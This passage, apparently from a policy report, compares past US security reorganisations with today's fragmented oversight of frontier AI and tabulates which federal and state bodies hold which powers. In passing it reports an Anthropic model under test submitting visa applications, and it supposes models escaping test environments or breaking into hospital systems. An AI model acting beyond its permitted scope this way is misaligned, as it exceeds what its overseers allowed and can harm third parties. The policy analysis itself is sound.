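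Some of the progress may not last. In October 2025 the department dissolved a key office that oversaw its major purchases, and some programmes lost as much as a fifth of their staff, according to HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions*. GAO had 459 recommendations to the department still open in March 2025, but that number is hard to interpret for a department with an annual discretionary budget of about $60 billion. GAO's findings measure how well the department runs itself, not whether Americans are safer than they would have been with 22 separate agencies, some of which would have had the same troubles on their own.

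The 1947 merger of the armed services may be a fairer comparison for the Department of Homeland Security than the 1986 reform. Goldwater-Nichols improved a merger that was almost forty years old, while the department was still new when Katrina hit. Merging agencies will probably lead to years of poor coordination before the benefits arrive, and a crisis may occur during that time.

### A director without a department

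The intelligence reform of 2004 addressed a different failure. Before the 2001 attacks, some agencies did not share information they had about the plotters. The Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and was also supposed to coordinate the other spy agencies, a combination Congress decided was impractical. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform After Five Years* (2010) describes how the new law came about. The committees that investigated the attacks asked for a director with full powers over management, budgets and personnel. The 9/11 Commission, an inquiry set up by Congress, published its own recommendations in July 2004, during an election campaign. President Bush and his opponent, John Kerry, both endorsed them, and Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on 17 December.

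Goldwater-Nichols served as a model for intelligence reform. Bansemer saw its influence in the plans for joint action, the shift of power among senior leaders and the rules on joint personnel. He doubted that the same approach would suit the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon was one department with four services, while there were 15 intelligence agencies, which came under six departments and answered to several committees of Congress. They also had to serve both the President and their own departments, whose needs often differed.

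The Act made the Director the President's principal adviser on intelligence, with authority to develop the budget for national intelligence and to move some money and staff between agencies. It also created an Office of the Director of National Intelligence, separate from any other agency. Congress placed the National Counterterrorism Center inside this office to serve as the government's primary organisation for analysing intelligence on terrorism.

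The Director had limited power over the budget. The Director drew it up, but the money Congress approved went to the agencies through the heads of their departments, according to the 2021 edition of the U.S. Code. To move funds later, the Director needed approval from the White House budget office and had to consult the affected departments. Congress could set further limits in its annual spending laws. A Director who wanted to pay for an urgent project out of another agency's budget therefore had to negotiate with officials who had their own reasons to refuse.

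The hardest argument was about the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, which intercept communications, run spy satellites and analyse images. They made up most of the American intelligence effort. Some reformers wanted to put them directly under the Director, which would have amounted to creating a department of intelligence. Opponents were strongest in the House, especially on its Armed Services Committee, and they had a serious case. Troops in combat depend on these agencies, and an air strike meant to spare civilians needs precise intelligence quickly. A Director in Washington might put the President's questions ahead of a commander's.

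Congress settled the matter in section 1018 of the Act, which told the President to issue guidelines on the Director's authority that preserved each department head's legal responsibilities. The clause helped the bill pass, but it also gave any Secretary who disliked an instruction from the Director a legal argument against it. If the two could not agree, only the President had authority over both.

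Five years later, opinions of the new system were divided. Three people had held the Director's post and none had lasted more than two years. An advisory board to the President reportedly found that ambiguities in the Act, and the three Directors' different approaches, had fuelled turf wars. The harshest assessment came from Patrick Neary, who directed strategy in the Director's own office. He wrote in 2010 that the intelligence agencies remained "fundamentally unreformed". In his view, the office had inherited its habits from an older staff that could coordinate agencies willing to work together but could not compel the others.

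One of Neary's examples was a month-long course where new analysts from different agencies would meet and learn common methods. The first reactions were good, so the Director's office tried to make the course compulsory. Some agencies then tried to get rid of it. The two sides compromised on an optional two-week course, and the CIA then stopped taking part. Agencies had also satisfied the joint duty rule by relabelling some of their own internal posts as joint duty, which Goldwater-Nichols had barred the armed services from doing.

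The office's defenders also cited successes. Dennis Blair, the third Director, credited closer cooperation with confirming the purpose of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Qom and with disrupting several threats to the United States. Thomas Fingar and Mary Margaret Graham, two former deputies, wrote that policies had once stopped analysts with the same security clearances from seeing one another's information, and that the Director's office had led the effort to change those policies. All three were praising their own work, but the change in access is a concrete example, and no single agency could easily have imposed it on the others. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the reform might need more time because the habits of intelligence agencies are unusually strong.

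### The bomb on Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to set off an explosive on an airliner from Amsterdam as it descended into Detroit. Embassy officials in Nigeria had recommended him for the No Fly List after meeting his father. Officials at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center decided the evidence was too thin and entered him only in a general database. The State Department could have revoked his visa, but its consular officer had failed to find it.

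The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed these among fourteen points of failure. Others had little to do with how Congress had divided authority. For instance, an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. The CIA held back an important report until after the attack. Analysts at several agencies were watching for attacks in Yemen and paid too little attention to the possibility of the same group striking the United States.

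The committee's most important finding was that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. Five years earlier, Congress had given the counterterrorism centre primary responsibility for analysing them. Yet the centre told the committee that no single body had "sole responsibility" for connecting the clues, or bore all the blame for failing to do so. Its daily reports covered only the most serious threats, and no office there examined all the lesser ones.

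Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, thought it useful that several agencies analysed the same threats, because one might notice what another had missed. In this case, though, both the CIA and the centre had access to all the relevant reports, and both missed the connection. The centre had preferred to treat the work as a team effort without clearly divided responsibilities. The senators concluded that overlap can reduce the risk of an oversight but cannot replace "one primary agency" with final responsibility.

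The limits on the Director's powers explain only part of the failure. The Director could not command the CIA or the State Department, but the centre belonged to the Director's own office, and according to Chambliss and Burr it was the only intelligence agency with access to every relevant database. Its managers did not need any Secretary's permission to assign lesser threats to particular analysts. Money may have been a problem, since the committee found the centre's analysis branch understaffed, and in the week before the attack Blair and the centre's director were discussing how to share out a $30 million cut. Still, the centre had the legal duty and most of the information, and its managers had not made that duty part of anyone's daily work.

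The committee acknowledged that hindsight made the clues look clearer than they had been among thousands of other reports. Its full findings remain classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much each failure contributed. The White House reached a broadly similar conclusion in its preliminary review, which described human errors and systemic breakdowns.

### The office's decline and its Director's new jobs

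The Office of the Director of National Intelligence grew from about 1,600 officials in 2010 to about 2,000 in January 2025. By then many Republicans, and some former intelligence officials, thought it had become far larger than Congress intended. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, launched a restructuring in August 2025, and the office described itself as "bloated" in a fact sheet. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had introduced a bill to cap its full-time staff at 650. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the office needed reform but accused Gabbard of politicising intelligence, as CBS News reported.

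Congress also reduced the Director's formal powers. In December 2025 it repealed the authority to set up new intelligence centres and the part of the 2004 Act on transferring staff between agencies, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. Even before the repeal, the Director had never had much power to move staff. A Senate bill reported in May 2026 would go further by abolishing several offices and limiting what the counterterrorism centre may do inside the United States.

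By mid-June 2026, when Gabbard left, the staff had fallen to about 1,300. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) shows that the reduction could easily continue because much of the workforce was on loan from the CIA and other agencies. Most of those who left that summer had simply been ordered back to their home agencies. The counterterrorism centre escaped significant cuts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

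Some critics object to the office's potential for politicization as well as its size. John Sipher, a former intelligence officer, argued that it had become "another perch from which intelligence can be politicized" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Putting one person above many agencies does create this risk, because a president who wants a particular answer has fewer people to press. That risk has to be weighed against the harm done when agencies do not share what they know.

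Jay Clayton became Director in August 2026. He wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating what are now 18 agencies, according to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) reports that by November he was asking some of the removed employees to come back.

Meanwhile the Director's responsibilities have expanded. President Trump put Clayton in charge of coordinating the government's approach to AI. In November Clayton also became acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a permanent one (Isenstadt and Curi 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Neither job came from the 2004 Act. The President's trust gives Clayton more influence than the Act alone would, but that influence could disappear quickly. Congress separated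 the Director from the CIA because it thought one person should not both run an agency and coordinate the others. Clayton now has three coordinating jobs and a much smaller staff than the office had two years ago.

### Plans for the whole government

The armed services and the spy agencies are only part of the national security system. Diplomats, aid workers and officials from the Treasury and the Department of Energy also take part in foreign crises. In July 2005 CSIS published a plan to make them work together, *Beyond Goldwater-Nichols* (Murdock, Flournoy and colleagues, 2005), which drew on seven working groups with more than 220 current and former officials. Murdock and colleagues complained that the government managed crises case by case and reinvented its methods of coordination every time.

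Most of the remedies would have strengthened the National Security Council, a standing body of agency heads that coordinates their work but usually cannot command them. The council's staff would gain one office for long-term strategy and another for planning complicated operations abroad. Every four years, the government would review its national security strategy and the capabilities needed to carry it out. The President would sign classified planning guidance for all the agencies, and the council would examine their budgets with the White House budget office. Officials would have career incentives to serve outside their own agency. Interagency task forces that could deploy at short notice would coordinate operations on the ground.

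The plan let each department keep its money, staff and legal powers. It also said that the council's staff should stay out of running operations. This was sensible, since White House advisers are poorly placed to do that, but it meant that a department could still agree to a plan and then send few people. Each task force would have had two leaders, a civilian appointed by the President and a military commander, although Goldwater-Nichols had worked best where it made one person responsible.

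The Project on National Security Reform, led by Locher and guided by a coalition of 22 prominent figures, was more ambitious. It issued *Forging a New Shield* on 26 November 2008. In a statement in The American Interest's *Forging a New Shield* (2009), the coalition warned that the national security system was "increasingly misaligned with a rapidly changing global security environment". The project proposed to replace the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council with a single council, and to give teams from several agencies real authority over particular problems. It also wanted budgets organised by mission instead of by department, and new committees in Congress to oversee the whole system.

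Very little of this became law. President Obama combined the staffs of the two White House councils in 2009, a change close to one the CSIS team had recommended, but this did not require a new statute. When the Project on National Security Reform closed, a former participant wrote in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Matters Military* that the project had changed the debate but had not achieved comprehensive reform. Phrases such as "whole of government" had spread more widely than the changes they described.

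Lack of interest in Congress is only part of the explanation. Congress had paid for the second phase of the CSIS study, and the Project on National Security Reform had a federal mandate. The reformers also had experience, since Nunn chaired the CSIS board. But in 1985 Nunn and Goldwater had led the committee that oversaw the one department they wanted to change, while twenty years later the reformers had to persuade outsiders. Brookings' *New Security for New Threats* grew out of meetings with members and staff of Congress from October 2006 to May 2007, and its author was assisting Locher at many of them. The plans affected many committees, and even a sympathetic member could usually speak for only one.

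The supporters also had no recent disaster to create urgency. The 2002 and 2004 laws followed the September 11 attacks, and an election campaign added momentum to the 9/11 Commission's proposals. *Forging a New Shield* appeared during a financial crisis and a change of president. The new president could adopt the convenient parts without a law and ignore the rest, and cabinet secretaries had little reason to ask for less control over their budgets.

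Experts also disagreed about the diagnosis. In testimony published as CSBA's *National Security Reform Challenges and Requirements*, a witness praised the project's work but thought the root problem was a lost ability to make good strategy, which new committees and teams would not cure. When the journal American Diplomacy published Landis's *An Analysis of "Forging a New Shield"* (2009), its editor suggested it might be just as well if the government forgot the report. These explanations fit the facts, but nobody has tested them against each other. A determined president might also have overcome several of the obstacles.

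### What the Pentagon had in 1986

Four conditions helped Goldwater-Nichols, and the later attempts mostly lacked them.

| Condition | Pentagon, 1986 | Homeland Security, 2002 | Intelligence, 2004 | Plans for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common superior below the President | Secretary of Defense | New Secretary | Director, without command of most agencies | None with power over departments |
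| One budget | Yes | Yes, for the merged agencies | Joint budget, but money passed through departments | Joint reviews of separate budgets, or budgets by mission |
| One career system | Common promotion laws for officers | Largely separate agency careers | Separate agency careers | Incentives to serve elsewhere |
| A few supportive committees | Two Armed Services Committees, eventually both in favour | Many committees | Several, with different priorities | No committee with authority over the whole |

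The common superior mattered because someone had to settle the disputes that the Act could not cover in advance. When the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense disagreed, they had to bargain or take the matter to the President, who has little time for disputes over staff and satellites. A single budget let the superior back decisions with money. Promotions gave people a personal reason to cooperate when no one could watch them every day. The committees had to pass the law and later notice when the Pentagon neglected it.

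Homeland Security shows that a superior and a budget are not enough. The department had both when Hurricane Katrina hit, but it was new, its agencies still had their old habits, and its leaders acted late. It also had to deal with an unusually large number of congressional committees, which security experts were still urging Congress to reduce years later, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*. Because the cases are few and differ in many ways, the four conditions are a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. They can still be used to predict where a copy of the 1986 reform is likely to run into trouble.

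For AI oversight, the condition Congress could most easily create is a common superior for part of the work. It could place the civilian staff who test frontier models and the staff who penalise violations under one Secretary, who could then settle their disputes. Military and intelligence agencies would almost certainly remain outside, for the same reasons as in 2004, so the Secretary would still have to bargain with them over classified tests and threats. Congress could also give the work one budget, but only for staff it moves or money it sets aside for the purpose. If the money passed through several departments, each could protect its own priorities when funds ran short.

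A single career system is much less likely. The engineers, investigators and intelligence analysts who would do the work have different employers and pay scales, and many could leave for an AI company. A small number of shared posts is more realistic than a promotion rule for everyone. Committees might support a bill if it stays narrow enough for a few chairs to control, but more chairs will have a say if it affects more departments.

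Even if Congress met all four conditions, they would cover only the federal government. The Secretary of Defense could give orders to everyone Goldwater-Nichols affected. AI developers, however, own the models and employ many of the people who understand them best. The government can compel developers only as far as the law allows, and beyond that it depends on contracts and their consent. US states also have their own laws, attorneys general and courts. Congress can override a state's AI law, but the Constitution does not let it order state officials to enforce a federal one. Hurricane Katrina is a better comparison than the Pentagon on this point, because the federal government had a department and a Secretary responsible for disaster response but still needed the agreement of a governor who could refuse.

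## Listing who holds which power over frontier AI

Before Congress moves an office or creates a regulator, somebody has to find out what the existing agencies can do. In 1986, the Goldwater-Nichols negotiators learned that "full operational command" meant little until they replaced it with a list of what a commander could do. "Oversight of AI" is at least as vague, since it can describe both an agency that can fine developers and one that can only invite them to meetings. A reform that treats these agencies alike will probably fail.

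An inventory divides oversight of frontier AI into separate powers and records who holds each one. In the United States in December 2026, several federal agencies share voluntary arrangements with developers, while the binding duties written specifically for frontier models come from state laws.

### How to make the inventory

The inventory is a table in which each row is an action an official may need to take. Six rows cover most of the work: see a model before release, designate it as dangerous, demand information from its developer, receive incident reports, order a halt, and penalise violations. Evaluation, incident response and enforcement are too broad to be rows, because an agency can hold some of the powers each one requires without holding the rest. Evaluation, for example, requires both access to a model and the power to decide which test results count as dangerous, and American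 agencies do not hold those two powers in the same way.

Each column should name the specific body that decides, so "Department of Defense" is too broad a label for a power that belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's agency for electronic spying and for protecting secret networks. State governments and White House task forces also need columns, even if no law created the task force.

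Each cell records the legal basis of the power (a statute, an executive order, a contract or a promise) and whether it is binding or voluntary. It should also show whether the body holds the power alone, shares it or only gives advice. The word "binding" should be used carefully, because an executive order can bind agencies without binding companies.

The list is more useful if it also records who can revoke each power. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so an inventory made a week earlier would have included a binding federal power that no longer exists.

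A blank cell should mean that someone has read the law and found no power there. Cells that nobody has checked yet need a different mark, or readers will mistake an unfinished inventory for a gap in the law.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The main federal text is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and much of section 2 directs agencies to protect their own networks. Section 2(c) gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, 30 days to issue "Binding Operational Directives". These bind civilian federal agencies and give CISA no power over AI developers.

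In section 2(d), Trump told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. A bank, for example, could report a flaw that an AI model had found in payment software. It is much less clear that the clearinghouse should also receive reports of a model escaping from a test environment, so it fills only part of the row for incident reports.

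Section 3 makes three departments jointly responsible for the framework for frontier models: the Treasury, Defense (the "Department of War" in the order) acting through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. They had until 1 August to do the work. Trump also required them to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce therefore has to be consulted but has no veto, which is odd for the department that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing body. The order does not mention CAISI.

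Section 3 has no rule for resolving disagreements among the three departments. The President is the lowest official with authority over all of them, and the same weakness hampered the Director of National Intelligence after 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the agencies responsible for each of the order's tasks, with the lead agency first. It puts the Treasury first for the voluntary framework and the NSA first for the tests behind it. That is a reasonable guess at how the work would divide, but section 3 makes the three departments equal.

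Section 3(a), by contrast, puts one person in charge. The departments must build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others at the Pentagon. Neither the Treasury nor Commerce is on that list. The Treasury therefore shares responsibility for the framework, but an official in another department decides its scope.

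Section 3(a) makes the NSA's director responsible for the threshold, but it is less clear who applies it to a particular model. Under section 3(b), a developer may ask "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies. The order does not name an office to answer, though the NSA seems likely. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

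Once a model qualifies, section 3(b) invites its developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period. The developer may also help choose the partners. The order provides no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so no agency can cite the order as its reason for refusing a release. The clause does not stop Congress from creating a licensing system, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

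The order mentions punishment only in section 4, where Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The crimes are identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, all of which existed long before the order. They mostly require intent, so they apply much more readily to a criminal who misuses a model than to a developer whose model did something nobody expected.

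The Congressional Research Service published its analysis on 9 July, while the framework was still being developed. It found that the order left unclear how much money and staff technical work such as testing AI models would need, and which organisations should do it. Agencies have to pay for everything from existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. The service also listed three ways a voluntary framework could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to join, the threshold might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Later classified guidance may have addressed some of these points, but it could not have prevented a developer from declining without making participation compulsory.

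Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on national security uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which may include joint testing. Two more bodies might therefore ask a developer for access, again by agreement.

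### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn Trump added another layer of oversight, this time inside the White House. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The same day he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hence the task force that followed on 4 October was named the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force.

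Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the people named here comes from the Commerce Department or from Homeland Security, which shares responsibility for the framework in Executive Order 14409.

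The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as the protection of computer systems and essential services, biological and other work that people could misuse, and the control of models and accountability for them. At least the biological part goes beyond the cyber threats that define a covered frontier model.

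*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains how the members divided up the work. Michael is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton was to run a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Clayton now also fills that post, and so leads the group alone unless someone else has taken Cairncross's place. Clayton is also among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold. An inventory that lists only offices would not show that one person holds all these roles.

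The task force had acted before it had a charter. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the incident prompted the group's first "action". Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Although this sounded like a regulator's warning, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the SI Force has no statutory authority. The October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

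### What the December deadline is worth in law

On 3 December the task force and the six companies set the following deadlines for the accord, according to a White House statement reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

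The deadline has no legal force. The body that negotiated it cannot make rules, and the companies agreed to the dates under a voluntary accord. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, observed that a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

The accord's wording would cause problems even if it were a contract. A company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, because the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. The parties have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls are supposed to cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by the news site Semafor. An auditor hired this month might therefore not know the full scope of the audit.

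### The states and the older federal laws

The first binding duties in this inventory are at the state level. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models. Developers must report serious incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. That office cannot punish anyone, and only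 the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York divides the work similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments set it to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table in an inventory dated December 2026 should include these powers, with a note that nobody can use them yet.

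Illinois should have its own column. The cells for Illinois's receiving and enforcing offices should be marked "not yet checked" until their names are taken from the statute, which anyone relying on the inventory should do first. California and New York both separate the two functions, but Illinois may not.

The two columns may cover different models, because California's threshold is a public number and the NSA's is a classified test score. A very large model with modest hacking skills could be a frontier model under California's threshold but not a covered model under the NSA's, and a small model specialised for hacking could be the reverse.

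The state law could also make the White House deadline legally enforceable. If a large developer promises an external audit in its published framework, California can penalise it for breaking that promise. The accord does not require any company to include such a promise in its framework, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker response to the worry that a state might learn from a report that a model is dangerous and have no authority to stop it.

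The last two entries in the table are older federal powers. The FTC can order companies to file reports and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as a developer falsely telling customers that an outside auditor had checked its model. The Justice Department can investigate and prosecute the crimes listed in Executive Order 14409. These laws apply to developers as they do to everyone else, though Congress wrote none of them for frontier models.

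### The finished table

In the table below, "order" means Executive Order 14409. "None" means that the body has no such power under the order, the accord, the two state laws or the general federal laws described above.

| Power | NSA | Treasury and CISA | Commerce (NIST, CAISI) | SI Force | Justice and FTC | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a model before release | Voluntary, shared; order, 3(b) | Voluntary, shared; order, 3(b) | Voluntary; agreements with developers | None | None | None |
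| Designate it as dangerous | Director sets cyber threshold, with no duty for developers; order, 3(a) | CISA advises on threshold; order, 3(a) | Advises on the framework; order, 3 | None | None | None |
| Demand information | None | None | None | Requests only | Binding, case by case; general law | Binding; state laws |
| Receive incident reports | Helps with software flaws, voluntary; order, 2(d) | Treasury leads on software flaws, voluntary; order, 2(d) | None | Voluntary; system planned | None | Binding; state laws |
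| Order a halt | None | None | None | None | Only by proving a breach of other law | None |
| Penalise | None | None | None | None | Binding; general law | Binding; state laws |

The number of gaps depends on what counts as holding a power. If voluntary arrangements count, the only gap is that nobody can order a halt simply because a model is dangerous. If only powers that bind developers count, there are three gaps, because nobody can require access to a model before release and the NSA's designation does not oblige developers to do anything. If state powers are also excluded, there are four, because no federal body can require incident reports. The two remaining powers, to demand information and to penalise, rest on laws Congress wrote for other purposes.

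Four rows have overlaps. Early access has the most, because the three departments in the order want it and NIST has had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The overlap may be useful if the NSA tests for hacking and CAISI looks for something else. It wastes time if both run the same tests, and it is dangerous if each assumes the other has run them.

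The overlap in incident reports looks more troublesome. A developer whose model broke into a hospital's computers might have to report it to California, feel obliged to warn the SI Force, and want to tell the Treasury's clearinghouse about the flaw the model had used. Neither the order nor the accord requires those three to inform one another. California's law allows its emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, but no such standard exists yet.

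Powers to impose penalties and demand information overlap too, though this is less worrying. The FTC, the Justice Department and the state attorneys general enforce different laws, and American companies are used to dealing with all of them.

Because the order focuses on hacking, the table should also be redone for other dangers. A single table for "frontier AI" hides how the powers differ from one danger to another. A table for biological weapons would omit the NSA's threshold and the voluntary framework that depends on it, leaving NIST's agreements as the main route to early federal access.

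### Influence that the table does not show

In 2026 the government has more power over AI developers in practice than the table shows. On paper, the SI Force has almost none, and developers may release any model they like. But the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a released model with advanced cyber capabilities, a power that neither the order nor the accord gives to anyone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that a pending Senate bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. This is the judgement of journalists, and one suspension is not enough to show that a licensing system exists. But if the judgement is even roughly right, the word "voluntary" in the first row is misleading, because developers may be taking part out of fear of what would happen if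 they refused.

The SI Force's members also hold powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can open an investigation, Michael is a senior official at a department that buys AI, and Clayton and Bessent run agencies that developers cannot easily risk offending. None of them needs to make a threat, because a company that receives a request from the group will consider all of those powers.

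Another possible explanation for why the companies accepted the December deadline is that it requires little of them. They can easily hire an auditor when no one has set the scope of the audit or the date its results are due. If all six companies meet the deadline, that will be weak evidence of the SI Force's influence. Much stronger evidence would be a company delaying a profitable release, or reporting an embarrassing incident that no law required it to disclose, because the task force had asked.

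The table can also make an office look more powerful than it is. It may have a clear legal right to receive incident reports but no staff who can understand them. Before the attempted bombing of Flight 253, the National Counterterrorism Center had the duty and the data, but its managers had not assigned the work to anyone. The NSA's threshold could likewise have little effect if the most important developers stay out of the framework.

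Informal influence works quickly and can deal with a danger that no legislator foresaw. But a developer that gives in to a phone call has no written decision to appeal, and its competitors cannot tell whether they would have received the same call. Informal influence also depends on particular people, so it could vanish if someone resigns or the President's mood changes, whereas California's Attorney General will have the same powers under the next governor.

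A second sheet can correct for some of this. For each power, it should record the last time anyone used it or something like it, who made the request, whether the company complied and how long that took. This requires interviews as well as documents, preferably with people on both sides, because officials tend to overstate their influence and companies have reasons to understate it. Interviewers could ask a developer's lawyers what they think would happen if the company declined. If the lawyers name an official who isn't listed in that row of the table, a reform that moves only the formal powers won't change that official's influence. For example, Congress could transfer the whole voluntary framework to Commerce, and developers might still call the White House first.

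## Choosing between a merger, a lead agency and a council

Once an inventory has shown where the gaps and overlaps are, Congress can merge functions into one agency, name a lead agency, create a coordinating council, or deliberately let several agencies do the same work. A merger attracts the most attention and takes the longest. It would be the wrong first step for most of the defects in American oversight of frontier AI, because it would disrupt the work of the few officials who can test these models and would not create any of the missing powers.

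### Four structures

A merger puts staff, money and legal powers under one head, who can settle disputes that would otherwise go to the President. It also causes a long period of disruption, as at the Department of Homeland Security, and some functions may permanently lose staff and influence. When Britain merged its energy and climate department into its business department in 2016, some people worried that climate change would get less attention without its own cabinet minister, as Johnstone reported in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (2019). Such losses are hard to see from outside because the organisation chart doesn't show them.

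A lead agency is responsible for a task to which other agencies contribute. Naming one causes little disruption, since nobody changes employer, and it makes it harder for each agency to assume that another is handling the task. But the lead agency depends on the other agencies and cannot order them to help. When the arrangement fails, they contribute late or send people too junior to make decisions, and the lead agency can only complain.

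A coordinating council, such as the National Security Council, suits agencies whose decisions are individually reasonable but inconsistent with each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)*, written by former officials, describes how such bodies fail. Members protect their legal powers, so they usually settle on a compromise that requires little of anyone. They avoid proposals that would need more money than the President has requested. An agency that dislikes a project may skip the meetings and then object at the last minute that it wasn't consulted. In one case, nearly eight years of talks with the European Union on sharing health data collapsed because the American health department's expert died and the department named no successor. The memo draws on the former officials' experience with science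 agencies, so it doesn't show how often councils fail.

A council can do more if Congress gives it the power to make a decision itself. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members include the Treasury Secretary, as chair, and the heads of the main financial regulators. The council can place a large nonbank financial firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, agree. The council decides which firms are dangerous, and the Federal Reserve then uses its own staff to supervise them.

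Deliberate overlap requires no reorganisation, but companies pay part of its cost. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues linked overlapping agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships. When overlap fails, two agencies give companies contradictory orders, or both know of a danger and neither acts.

### When a second agency helps

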